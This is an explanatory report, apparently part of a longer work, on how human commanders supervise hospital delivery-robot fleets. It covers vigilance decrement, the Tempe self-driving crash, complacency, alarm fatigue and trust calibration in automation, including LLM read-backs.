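Freeing Robot 5 would take three minutes. Freeing Robot 7 may take two minutes if the porter only has to move a trolley, or twelve if the robot has a fault. Robot 7 would then take eight minutes to drive to the lab. Alternatively, the porter could take the sample out of the drawer in one minute and walk it to the lab in seven. Handing it over takes another minute in either case, and the walk from the lab to Robot 5 takes five. The table uses Siwek and Świetlicka's weight of 4 for a specimen.

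| | Sample delivered after | Weighted lateness | Robot 5 free after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free Robot 7 first, trolley in the way | 15 min | 0 | 13 min |
| Free Robot 7 first, fault | 25 min | 40 | 23 min |
| Carry the sample first | 13 min | 0 | 21 min |
| Free Robot 5 first, then carry the sample | 17 min | 8 | 4 min |

The porter should go to Robot 7 and carry the sample to the lab. Going to the nearest robot first would make the sample two minutes late. If the porter freed Robot 7 and let it deliver the sample, the sample would arrive just in time at best, and only if someone in the lab was ready to receive it. If 20 minutes were left instead of 15, the porter could spend two minutes trying to free the robot and still have time to walk.

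The commander also has to cancel Robot 7's order. Otherwise, once somebody frees the robot, it may drive to the lab with an empty drawer and call a technician to unload it.

The decision changes if Robot 5 is blocking lift A while lift B is closed to robots, and Robot 2 is waiting behind Robot 5 with antibiotics due in ten minutes. Robot 2 needs six minutes to deliver them once the lift is clear. If the porter carries the sample first, the antibiotics arrive 17 minutes late, which adds 17 to the weighted lateness. If the porter frees Robot 5 first, the antibiotics arrive on time and the sample is two minutes late, which adds 8. The porter should therefore free Robot 5 first, although its linen is the least urgent of the three loads.

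This answer depends on weights that the hospital has to choose. If two minutes could spoil the sample, a weight of 4 is too low. In that case, the commander should have the porter carry the sample first and look for a nurse near lift A who can push Robot 5 aside.

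## How attention fails

Before the commander can decide whether Robot 7's blood sample is more urgent than Robot 5's linen, they have to notice that both robots are stuck. People are bad at watching a screen for hours while almost nothing goes wrong, as the commander must on a quiet night. They are also bad at noticing a second problem while dealing with the first, which the commander must do when several robots stop at once.

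### Long watches with few faults

In 1943, Norman Mackworth began studying why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. He built a dial whose pointer moved in equal steps and occasionally made a double step, which participants had to report. The test lasted about two hours, and *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* notes that even highly motivated people struggled to stay attentive for that long. Mackworth's participants missed about 15 percent of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

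Mackworth also looked for remedies. According to *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, so a manager who tells the night commander to concentrate harder will probably achieve little.

Signals are much rarer for the commander than in the laboratory. Klein and Feltmate show typical curves of the decline from three laboratories, all with about 30 signals an hour, while the example hospital has four faults a night. Rarity seems to make people less ready to report what they see. In an experiment from the 1960s, people looked at a row of six disks every two seconds and had to report when one was slightly larger than the others. The share of rows with a larger disk ranged from 2 to 36 percent. When larger disks were rarer, people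 reported a smaller share of them and made fewer false reports.

The commander's task is easier than Mackworth's test in one respect, because the double step was over in a moment, while a "node unreachable" error stays on the screen until the robot accepts a new order. A commander who misses the error at first can still find it a minute later, and the system can play a sound to draw attention to it. The vigilance decrement should matter most for problems that raise no alert, such as a robot standing at a lift door or a person lying on the floor in a camera view.

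### What changes during a watch

Researchers still disagree about why people miss more signals as time passes. Many use signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell a signal from everything else from how readily they report one. The first of these is called sensitivity, or d′:

d′ = z(share of signals reported) − z(share of other events wrongly reported)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve. The invented figures below show three ways a commander could go from reporting 84 percent of faults to 69 percent.

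| | Faults reported | False reports | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 84% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Later, more reluctant to report | 69% | 7% | 2.0 |
| Later, worse at telling faults from normal events | 69% | 16% | 1.5 |
| Later, not attending 18 percent of the time | 69% | 13% | 1.6 |

The detection rate is the same in all three later rows, so it can't show what has changed. *Beyond detection rate* also stresses this limitation. The last row is hard to interpret even with signal detection theory. Its figures suggest that the commander has become both less sensitive and more reluctant to respond, but the commander still sees as well as ever while looking.

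The dispute began with two studies in 1963. Broadbent and Gregory found that people became more reluctant to report, but detections did not fall in their study, which weakens it as evidence about the decline. Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity. In the same year, Jerison and Pickett suggested that people may stop attending to the display.

More than sixty years later, Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, write that no single theory accounts for the vigilance decrement. They cite a 2026 study by McCarley and colleagues in which people's reluctance to report a signal, lapses of attention and guessing changed over time, but their ability to distinguish signals did not. If that result holds for fleet screens, larger or brighter robot icons would help little, because a tired commander can still tell a stopped robot from a moving one. A sound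 that brings the commander back to the screen should help more. Making a suspicion quick to check should also help, for example with a camera view that opens in one tap.

### Breaks, feedback and a second task

Attention may decline over a long period of watching because the task is too hard or because it is too easy, and the remedies differ. According to *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination*, overload theories hold that watching uses up a limited mental resource faster than it can recover, while underload theories hold that the task demands so little that people respond automatically and their thoughts drift. Lupiáñez and colleagues point to experiments in which more motivation and interest reduced the decline, which is hard to explain if people have run out of a resource.

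An overloaded commander needs rest, while an underloaded one might benefit from a second task. In an early experiment relevant to both ideas, people watched Mackworth's dial and also pressed buttons when lights occasionally flashed. Without breaks, they detected fewer double steps and responded to the lights more slowly as time passed, so the second task did not prevent the decline. Both effects were much smaller when people took a 30-second break every five minutes.

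The lights were more useful as a gauge of attention, since people who were responding to them quickly were also at their best with the dial. A fleet manager could likewise record how long the commander takes to answer routine prompts and suggest a break when the answers slow down. But with only a few prompts a night, it would have little data, and extra prompts would interrupt the commander.

Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026) report in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* that regular feedback reduces the decline in attention over time, though the benefit depends on a person's cognitive ability. The hospital could base this feedback on how long the commander took to act on each fault. But with a fault every two hours, an hourly report would often be empty unless the software added practice faults.

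The evidence for short watches is stronger, but they need a second trained person. If two people took turns every half hour, the hospital would pay for two commanders to deal with four faults. It makes more sense to let the commander do other work nearby and rely on an alert for every problem the software can detect.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and one operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the US, described the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

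The car was moving for 31.5 minutes of the 39-minute trip. For 34 percent of that time, the operator was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. According to the NTSB, the operator had put a phone there and was streaming a television show. The longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and came on the same stretch of road as the crash, one lap earlier. The last one began 6 seconds before the impact and lasted 5 seconds.

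The car's sensors first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and it discarded the record of her movement each time the classification changed. With 1.2 seconds left, it detected that a collision was imminent. It was designed to then delay emergency braking for one second, partly to give the operator time to act, but it did not alert the operator until 0.2 seconds before the impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react.

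In 2023, the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* reports that the defence disputed what the operator had been looking at. The defence said the operator was looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone, while the show played on another phone on the passenger seat. The operator was looking away from the road in either case, but the defence's version is closer to a hospital commander's situation, because answering calls and messages is part of the commander's job.

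The NTSB found no evidence of fatigue, and the trip was much shorter than a normal shift. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting a system's failures when it rarely fails. Making the robots more reliable may therefore make the commander worse at noticing the failures that remain.

About 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned that it was handing back control, and the operator took over 3 seconds later. One response is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that people who have stopped watching can still act when something alerts them.

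Uber had also removed a safeguard in the autumn of 2017, when it stopped putting a second employee in each car. That employee's job was to record unusual events, but they could also notice a hazard or see the operator using a phone. Cameras still filmed the remaining operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. In occasional checks between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules, so the Tempe operator was not the only one to do so.

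When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber put a second person back in each car. It also installed a camera that sounds a chime if the driver looks away from the road for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. Uber cut driving time to four hours per shift, with a compulsory break after two. The NTSB judged that the second person and the camera begin to address the lack of oversight. It gives no figures on how much less the operators looked away afterwards, so the case doesn't show how much the camera helped. Operators can still drive for two hours without a break, while the performance of Mackworth's observers declined after half an hour.

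### When the robots are slow and indoors

At 44 miles per hour, the Uber car covered nearly 100 metres while the operator looked down for 5 seconds. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during tests and relied on the operator instead. A transport robot moving at 1.5 metres per second would cover 7.5 metres in the same time, and its scanner should stop it for a person even if the commander isn't looking.

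In a hospital, inattention mostly causes delay. If a robot stops without raising an alert and the commander checks every robot once every ten minutes, the commander will discover the stop after five minutes on average and ten at most. A ten-minute delay hardly matters for linen, but it would use up two thirds of the time Robot 7 had left to deliver its blood sample.

A chime after a few seconds of looking away would therefore be a nuisance in a control room. An alert to the commander when nobody has checked the fleet for ten minutes would make more sense. The alert suggested earlier, for a loaded robot that stands still too long, needs no eye tracker. It also works when the commander is looking at the screen but thinking about something else, which a camera may not detect.

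### One robot takes all the attention

When several robots are in trouble, the commander has too much to watch rather than too little. Most of the evidence on this comes from other settings. Rey-Becerra and Wischniewski (2024), in *How Many Robots Is Too Many?*, reviewed 35 non-military studies of one person with several robots. Most involved search and rescue, and only three measured attention, all by how long robots spent waiting. The sessions also tend to be short. The experiments below lasted 8 or 15 minutes, and the runs in the 2026 drone study with the miniature city were even shorter. All of them were shorter than Mackworth's first half hour, so they can show the effects of overload but little about a long, quiet watch.

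Fixation means staying with one problem while others go unnoticed. The commander may be on the phone about Robot 7, trying a third route around the bed, and not look at the rest of the map for 10 minutes. The harm depends on how often the other robots need help. In the demanding fleet used earlier to explain fan-out, a robot runs for 18 minutes on average before it stops. If the other 11 robots are all running when the commander turns to Robot 7, about one will have stopped after 2 minutes and nearly five after 10. On the quiet night with four faults, the chance of another fault in those 10 minutes is less than one in ten.

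A display that zooms in on one robot, like the early version in the drone study, can make fixation more likely. Keeping a list of open alerts visible beside Robot 7's details would help prevent this. The software could also show a reminder when the commander has spent five minutes on one robot while two others are waiting. Such a reminder seems sensible, but the drone study did not test one.

People also take on more robots than they can look after. *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* (Crandall, Cummings and colleagues, 2011) examined how 16 people had handled the maze task described earlier. With eight robots, only three people held some back, although teams of four to six robots scored better on average. The others sent too many into the maze and then had to rush them out in the last minute, often too late.

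The display already showed which robots needed help. An earlier report on the same task, *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Crandall and Cummings, 2008), concluded that these visual alerts were insufficient. An alert can help the commander find the next robot in trouble, but it doesn't reduce the number that will need help. To reduce that number, the fleet manager could keep linen robots at their base whenever several alerts are open.

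### Changes during a phone call

When a robot stops while the commander is watching it, the change is easy to see. If it stops while the commander is looking away, the screen then shows only a stationary robot among others. The commander has to remember that it was moving before, or work out that it should be. In Cummings and Mitchell's drone study, problems nobody had noticed caused most of the waiting time.

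In *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*, Lewis, Chien and colleagues measured how much a list of faults helps supervisors. Thirty people each supervised six simulated robots that searched an office building for victims. Robots sometimes failed, and the person then had to steer them to their next point. In one 15-minute session, people had to spot the failures from the map and small camera pictures. In another, a panel beside the map showed every robot's status and marked the failed ones in yellow.

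The panel reduced the total time that failures went unnoticed from 1,210 to 933 seconds per session, or by 23 percent. Six robots working for 15 minutes make 5,400 robot-seconds, so the share of robot time lost to unnoticed failures fell from about 22 to 17 percent. The panel did not help people find more victims. After selecting a robot that had a victim in view, people with the panel took slightly longer to mark the victim on the map, 17.6 seconds instead of 14.9. Lewis and colleagues treat this time as a measure of how well people understood the robot's surroundings.

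The remaining 933 seconds show that people don't respond at once even when the failures are in front of them. The panel was purely visual, and their main task was searching for victims. A hospital commander whose main task is dealing with stopped robots would probably respond sooner, though not during a phone call.

Another remedy is a list of what changed while the commander was away. *Attention allocation for human multi-robot control* (Chien, Lin and colleagues, 2018) describes earlier work that used such a history to restore awareness after an interruption. Chien and colleagues warn that reading a long list takes effort, and that people may fix their attention on the list and neglect what is happening now. After a four-minute call, a commander needs to see only "Robot 9 stopped 3 minutes ago, carrying antibiotics", not the 30 route points that robots passed during the call. The line can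 disappear once Robot 9 is moving again.

### Letting software choose the next robot

The commander also loses time with every switch from one robot to another. Chien and colleagues summarise research showing that people respond more slowly and make more errors when they alternate between tasks than when they repeat one, partly because the previous task lingers in the mind. The commander also has to find out where the next robot is, what it was doing and why it stopped.

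Software could plausibly reduce this effort by choosing which robot the person should help next. Crandall and colleagues used a simulation to find which kinds of robot a person should help first in each minute of the maze task. The simulation predicted that eight-robot teams would score nearly three points more if people followed this order.

Twelve people then tried it in three ways. They chose robots themselves, chose with the recommended robots highlighted in orange, or pressed "Next" and received a robot the software had picked. The scores did not differ significantly, though they were slightly lower when the software chose. With so few participants, the test could have missed a modest benefit, but there was no sign of the predicted one.

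The main reason seems to have been that people needed time to understand a robot they had not chosen. Each interaction took about 1.6 seconds longer than when people chose the robot themselves, roughly a tenth of the time people spent on a robot in the earlier eight-robot sessions. When Crandall and colleagues put the longer times into the simulation, its predictions matched the results. The simulation was also fragile. A computer upgrade had made the mouse's scroll wheel more sensitive, which cut the time for one part of the task from 20 to 15 seconds and made the original forecast unusable.

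The participants' opinions were clearer than their scores. Eight of the 12 liked the highlighted suggestions best, and eight liked the automatic choice least, although they rated their workload lower with it. Some said the suggestions had drawn their attention to robots they might have missed. About 60 percent of their choices matched the suggestions, compared with 50 percent when they saw none, so they were not following the suggestions blindly.

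Lewis and colleagues ran a second experiment in which the order of repairs should have mattered more. Thirty people supervised eight robots with four types of failure, some quicker to fix than others. In theory, a person who always starts with the quickest repair fixes the most failures in a given time. The screen showed either all the failures or only one at a time. When it showed only one, that was either the quickest to fix or the one that had occurred first, and people had to deal with it before they could see the next.

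| Average per session | All failures visible | Shortest job only | Oldest failure only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures fixed | 17.8 | 17.0 | 15.7 |
| Victims in view but not marked | 15 | 13 | 11 |
| False victim marks | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

People found about the same number of victims in all three conditions. Contrary to the theory, showing only the shortest job did no better than showing everything, although it did better than showing only the oldest failure. After selecting a robot, people who saw all the failures took a third less time to mark a victim than those who saw only the oldest. Lewis and colleagues suggest that people switch less efficiently to a robot they did not choose, or that the software's choice conflicted with their own plans.

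But people who saw all the failures overlooked the most victims and reported more frustration. Choosing among failures apparently took attention away from the search. A hospital commander's main task is fixing failures, so the first row of the table matters most. The second row suggests that the commander's other tasks, such as answering a ward's call about a patient transfer, may suffer.

Chien and colleagues then tested what happens when the software misses failures. Forty-eight students supervised six robots and saw either the full list of failures or only the shortest job. The software detected either 90 or 50 percent of the failures. With the full list, people fixed more failures when detection was better, but they overlooked a larger share of the victims that came into view. Both differences fell just short of statistical significance. The robots also covered more ground when people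 fixed more failures, so more victims came into view in the same time, which may explain why people overlooked more. When people saw only the shortest job, they performed about the same at both levels of detection.

Together, these tests favour a full list with a suggested next robot that the commander can ignore. In the hospital, the software could highlight Robot 2 with its antibiotics while keeping Robots 5 and 7 visible. The commander may know that a porter is already standing next to Robot 5, a fact the software's calculation would leave out. A delay of 1.6 seconds per robot would matter little when helping one takes two minutes, but understanding a blocked corridor may take much longer than understanding a robot in a simulated maze.

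### Taking over after hours of watching

A person who notices a problem may still handle it badly after a long time spent only watching. Endsley and Kiris tested this in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). People made navigation decisions with different amounts of help from a computer, which then failed. Those who had left the decisions entirely to the computer were slower to decide after the failure than those who had worked without it. They had perceived the basic facts about as well but understood less of what they meant. People who had shared the decisions with the computer coped better than those who had only watched.

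The commander may see at once that Robot 7 has stopped (perception, the first of Endsley's three levels of situation awareness), but not realise that the obvious detour uses a lift that is closed for a patient. A commander who personally closed the lift twenty minutes ago would probably remember, but one who has watched the software run everything since midnight would have to look it up.

The hospital could keep the commander involved by leaving some decisions to them. Requiring the commander to approve every route would hold up too many robots, so decisions that can wait are better suited, such as the order in which linen robots leave the basement over the next hour. If the commander doesn't answer, the software could use its own order. It is uncertain whether a few such decisions a night would preserve the commander's understanding, since Endsley and Kiris studied short sessions with a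 single task.

The commander also has more time to catch up than the operator in Tempe, who looked up one second before the crash. When an alert ends a quiet spell, the screen could first show the orders in force, the closed lifts and the loads of all stopped robots. A 30-second delay while the commander reads this is usually better than sending Robot 7 to a closed lift.

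## How trust goes wrong

By three in the morning, the fleet manager has rerouted robots correctly dozens of times, and the commander has stopped checking its routes. Tiredness may contribute, but so does experience, since every check so far has taken time and found nothing wrong. This does no harm until the software sends Robot 7 to a lift that is closed for a patient. Experience can also make a commander trust warnings too little. After looking into ten false warnings, a commander may ignore the eleventh, even if it concerns a person lying on the floor.

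### Overreliance, underuse and calibrated trust

*Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022) uses Lee and See's 2004 definition of trust as the attitude that a system will help a person reach their goals in a situation that is uncertain or leaves them vulnerable. Reliance is behavior, such as accepting a route without looking at it. People usually rely on systems they trust, but a commander who distrusts the route planner may still accept its routes because they have to answer the phone.

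In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished the misuse of automation (relying on it too much) from its disuse (using it too little). They added "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a function without considering how this affects people's performance, and noted that abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse. For example, a hospital's purchase can lead to disuse if the detector it buys raises false alarms all night and the commander stops answering them.

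Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is in the current situation. Suppose the fleet manager's detours are right 98 percent of the time on an ordinary night, but only 70 percent of the time during patient transfers, because nobody enters the transfers in its records. A commander who accepts every detour does well on ordinary nights but relies too much on the software during transfers. The average accuracy over the whole month would hide this difference.

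Behaviour alone often doesn't show whether trust is too low. The nurses in Washington state who stopped giving blood samples to the delivery robot Moxi may have been underusing it, or they may have judged it correctly. To tell which, one would need to know how often Moxi was late and how much a late sample mattered.

Trust may also depend on more than how well a robot works. The computer model in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) assumes that a robot's successes and failures directly change a person's trust, and that how much they change it depends on how transparent the robot is, how visible the task is, and the person's expertise, length of service and general readiness to trust. If so, two commanders could watch the same robot fail and end up trusting it to different degrees.

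### Why people stop checking

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes the classic experiment on overreliance. In four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation, 40 people steered and managed fuel by hand while software monitored for malfunctions. They had to catch any malfunctions the software missed. For some participants, the software's detection rate stayed constant, either high or low. For others, it alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

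After about 20 minutes, people whose software had constant reliability caught substantially fewer of the problems it missed than people whose software varied in reliability. Parasuraman and colleagues called this complacency. When monitoring was the only task, however, people caught the misses very efficiently whether or not the software's reliability changed.

The experiment mainly compared constant with changing reliability. It suggests that people check less once a system has become predictable, but it doesn't show that better automation makes them check less. A hospital fleet that behaves much the same every night is closer to the constant condition.

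The second result seems to conflict with the vigilance decrement, since people who only monitored did well. But the sessions lasted 30 minutes, and malfunctions were presumably far more frequent than four a night. The experiment is more relevant to a busy commander, who is on the phone to a ward and leaves the robots to the software, than to an idle one.

Later research has largely confirmed the effect. According to the 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, experts become complacent as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't prevent it. The review also covers automation bias, in which people overlook problems that a decision aid has missed or follow its advice when it is wrong. Complacency and automation bias both depend heavily on where people direct their attention. A commander may therefore miss a bad route because they were looking at something else, rather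 than because they trusted the software too much.

Whether skipping checks is a mistake depends on what the checks would prevent. Suppose one detour in 200 is bad and checking a detour takes 30 seconds. The commander would spend 100 minutes, on average, to find one bad detour. If that detour would only have delayed some linen by ten minutes, the checks take more time than they save. If it would have sent a robot into a lift with a patient's bed, they might be worth it. A sensible commander would skip most checks but still look at every detour that involves an urgent load or a restricted lift. This commander would occasionally miss a bad linen route, but only a missed restriction would point to overreliance.

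### Following a faulty robot through smoke

People may follow a robot even when they have just seen it fail. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an experiment in which 42 volunteers, most of them students, followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. For some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and circled there twice. For several others, it stopped moving, and an experimenter told them it had broken down.

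Once the volunteers were in the conference room with the door closed, artificial smoke filled the hallway and set off an alarm. When they opened the door, they saw the robot, now brightly lit, pointing to an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the way they had come in. All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half of them had seen it guide people badly a few minutes earlier.

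The researchers then tried other kinds of failure with the remaining volunteers. Only mistakes during the emergency itself made people question the robot, and some still followed it towards a dark room with furniture in the way.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports several explanations the researchers considered for why volunteers followed the robot. The volunteers may have realised they were in no danger, wanted to be polite, or thought they had to follow it to finish the experiment. Students may also trust technology more than other people do. All 13 people in the main experiment who had seen the robot guide badly still followed it, but with so few people tested, as many as a fifth of people in general might refuse.

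The result also depended on the setting. In earlier tests on a computer, without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. Georgia Tech suggests that time pressure may have led people to see the robot as an authority figure. Nobody in the experiment was supervising a fleet from a control room, so for the hospital it supports only the modest conclusion that a commander who has seen the software make mistakes may still accept its suggestion when there is little time to think.

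### When most alarms are false

Underuse can arise from simple arithmetic. Suppose the hospital installs a detector that decides whether a stopped robot is dangerous, for example because it is blocking a fire door or standing beside someone who has fallen. Two percent of stops are dangerous. The detector catches 95 percent of these, but also flags 10 percent of harmless stops. In 1,000 stops, this gives:

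| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous stops | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Harmless stops | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 117 | 883 | 1,000 |

share of alarms that are real = 19 / (19 + 98) ≈ 16%

About five alarms in six are false, even though the detector classifies about 90 percent of stops correctly, because harmless stops are 49 times as common as dangerous ones. The share of real alarms would rise only to 17 percent if the detector caught every dangerous stop, but to 66 percent if it flagged 1 percent of harmless stops instead of 10.

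If the detector assessed 50 stops a night, it would raise about six alarms, one of them real. That is far below the 48 alarms per shift considered manageable in process plants. The commander would have time to answer all six, but might stop believing them because most would be false.

Designers often accept this trade-off deliberately. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes a "fail-safe approach" in which they set alarm thresholds low to miss as few critical events as possible. The detector then catches more dangerous stops, but people may become less likely to act on its alarms.

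### How people respond to false alarms

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, measured how people respond to alarms in a simulated chemical plant. Participants ordered supplies while an alarm system checked containers of the finished product. In the first experiment, 56 students had to decide whether to rework a container but could not check whether the alarm was correct. The share of alarms that were real ranged from 10 to 90 percent.

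When only 10 percent of alarms were real, people eventually answered about 16 percent of all alarms. (This is unrelated to the 16 percent calculated above, which is the share of alarms that are real.) Of the 35 people for whom at most half the alarms were real, 16 ignored more than 90 percent of them, 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered nearly all.

Ignoring the alarms was a sensible way to earn points, because a missed fault lost as many points as a needless repair. In a hospital, the two mistakes are not equally bad. With 98 false alarms for every 19 real ones, answering them all is worthwhile if missing a dangerous stop is more than about five times as bad as making a needless check. When the check takes 30 seconds and the danger is a blocked fire door, the commander should clearly answer every alarm.

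In a second experiment, 80 people could take about eight seconds to check the underlying data before deciding. With this option, they almost never ignored an alarm. Even when 90 percent of alarms were false, they checked most of them and made the right decision 98 percent of the time. When 90 percent were real, they were right only 87 percent of the time, because they acted on many alarms without checking.

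A third experiment lengthened each check to about 14 seconds and got similar results, but in a fourth, the benefit depended on how busy people were. Checking also took time from the other task. When at most half of the alarms were real, people who could check them completed about a fifth fewer supply orders than those in the first experiment. The hospital still has a strong reason to attach a camera view to each alarm, because a commander who gets six alarms a night has time to look at all of them.

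False alarms may also make people distrust a system when it is silent. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), 32 students followed a moving target with a joystick and watched a hard-to-read gauge. Some had no alarm, some had a perfect one, and the rest had an alarm that either raised 32 false alarms or missed 32 failures in 80 trials.

People whose alarm gave false alarms were worse at telling failures from normal readings than people whose alarm missed failures or people with no alarm at all. While their alarm was silent, they also followed the target less accurately than people with a perfect alarm, apparently because they kept checking the gauge. Yet their alarm had never missed a failure, and they knew which kind of mistake to expect. In contrast, Manzey and colleagues' participants kept relying on the alarm's silence however many false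 alarms they had seen. Dixon and colleagues had about eight people in each group, so it remains unclear whether false alarms also make people distrust an alarm's silence.

Experienced people outside the laboratory sometimes cope well with false alarms. Wickens, Rice and colleagues examined radar records of 497 warnings that aircraft were getting too close, from five control centres, in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*. About 45 percent of the warnings were false. Controllers at centres with more false warnings left more of them unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that they ignored true ones or responded late. Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the warning came. Their radar screens let them judge the danger for themselves, much as Manzey and colleagues' second group could check the data.

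Hospital staff already have too many alarms. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* cites estimates that 80 to 99 percent of hospital alarms are false or clinically insignificant. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* describes a study in which 93 percent of nurses reported that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. The robot detector should therefore alert the commander first, and alert a nurse only when the commander has looked at the camera and needs someone at the robot.

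### One bad robot in a fleet

A commander overseeing 12 robots may judge them all by the worst one. Shaw calls this "system-wide trust", as opposed to trusting each component separately. *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents* (Walliser, de Visser and Shaw, 2016) also describes a general tendency to apply trust broadly.

In Shaw's experiment, 161 students supervised four simulated drones that identified vehicles as friendly or hostile. The students could accept a drone's answer or look at a photograph first. For half of the students, one drone was right only 70 percent of the time, while the other three were always right. Some students knew each drone's accuracy beforehand and received feedback after every decision, while the others had to work out the drones' accuracy themselves.

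People who had to work out each drone's accuracy for themselves trusted and checked all four about equally. Trust based on the average accuracy, 92.5 percent, would have been too high for one drone and too low for the other three. People who knew the figures gave the least accurate drone a lower trust rating, but their decisions hardly improved.

Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms*, tested larger groups online. As more robots in a swarm deteriorated, people became less willing to rely on it, even after allowing for how well the swarm found its targets. They also judged it less efficient at finding targets and exploring the ground. These results may not apply fully to delivery robots, because the study measured intended rather than actual reliance and swarm robots coordinate more closely with their neighbours.

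A commander may also judge a robot at one task by how it did at another. *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018) found that people who watched a robot succeed or fail at one task changed their trust in it for other tasks, most strongly for similar ones. If Robot 7 gets stuck at a lift door, the commander may reasonably expect trouble at the next lift, but has less reason to doubt that the robot can keep a drawer locked.

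However, the commander is sometimes right to distrust the whole fleet after one robot fails. The hospital's robots share a map and a fleet manager, and probably run the same software. If an update makes Robot 7 misread the lift doors, the other 11 may well do the same. But a worn wheel on Robot 5 is no reason to distrust Robot 6. The screen could help by showing the cause next to each failure, such as "map error, may affect all robots" or "wheel fault, Robot 5 only".

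### Fluent replies and habitual confirmation

Speech may also create false trust by making it seem that the system has understood a request. If the commander asks for lift B to stay free, an LLM can reply "Certainly, I'll take care of that until the transfer is complete" whether it has chosen the patient's transfer or the blood samples'.

People may take such fluency as proof of understanding, but direct evidence about fleet commanders is missing. The closest evidence is an experiment cited by Zhang and colleagues, in which people wrongly believed that they and a robot understood each other when the robot put little effort into communicating. When the robot revealed how it had represented the scene, they reached a real understanding. This is another reason for a read-back to name the ward and the lift. Wang and colleagues list maintaining appropriate trust among the challenges for future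 research on LLMs and robots.

It is also plausible, though not measured, that commanders confirm read-backs out of habit. Zhang and colleagues cite findings that people get frustrated when a robot asks them to confirm something it has understood correctly, and expect it to stop asking as they become familiar with it. Such frustration makes habitual confirmation more likely, but these findings don't show that it happens.

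Better software could strengthen the habit. In the earlier illustration, about 13 in 100 spoken orders are wrong before the read-back, and a commander who catches nine out of ten of these errors lets 1.3 through. Suppose improved software gets only 1 order in 100 wrong, and the commander gradually stops reading the read-backs. Even if the commander now catches nothing, only 1 error per 100 orders gets through, slightly fewer than before. But the read-back no longer provides any protection, so if noise or a new accent later raises the error rate, all the extra mistakes will get through.

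The hospital could check its own records for signs of this. Reading 40 words takes several seconds, so a commander who confirms a 40-word read-back after one second can't have read it all. That may be harmless for routine linen jobs, but for orders that close a lift it would be a reason to change the screen, perhaps so that the commander has to choose the right transfer from two options instead of pressing "yes".

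### Showing confidence and explaining the plan

Shaw's result suggests that telling people how accurate a system is may not improve their decisions, though it seems an obvious way to calibrate trust. Shaw's participants received an overall accuracy figure for each drone, along with feedback. Information about each individual alarm could be more useful, because the commander could use it to decide which alarm to look at first.

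For instance, suppose the detector marks 25 of its 117 alarms as "likely", of which 15 are real, and the other 92 as "possible", of which 4 are real. The commander would have good reason to respond to the "likely" alarms at once. But only about 4 percent of the "possible" alarms would be real, and Manzey and colleagues' participants ignored most alarms they could not check even when 10 percent were real. Showing the detector's confidence would then speed up the response to 15 dangerous stops, but the commander might ignore the other 4 unless each alarm still came with a camera view.

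The confidence figure must also be accurate. If the LLM labels its interpretations "95 percent sure", the hospital should compare those interpretations with what commanders meant. If only 80 percent were correct, the display would encourage overreliance.

Explanations can also make a bad plan more persuasive, even though they can help the commander catch mistakes. If the fleet manager shows "using lift A because lift B is closed for a patient", the commander can spot a closure that should have ended an hour ago. But *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. The participants answered questions about texts and logic, not about robots, but a commander with little time could plausibly react the same way.

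The most useful explanations are probably those the commander can check quickly against something else. For example, the commander can check "Lift B closed since 01:00 for a transfer from Ward 4" with one phone call, whereas "This route offers the best overall efficiency" sounds reasonable but contains no specific fact to check.

### Recovering trust after a failure

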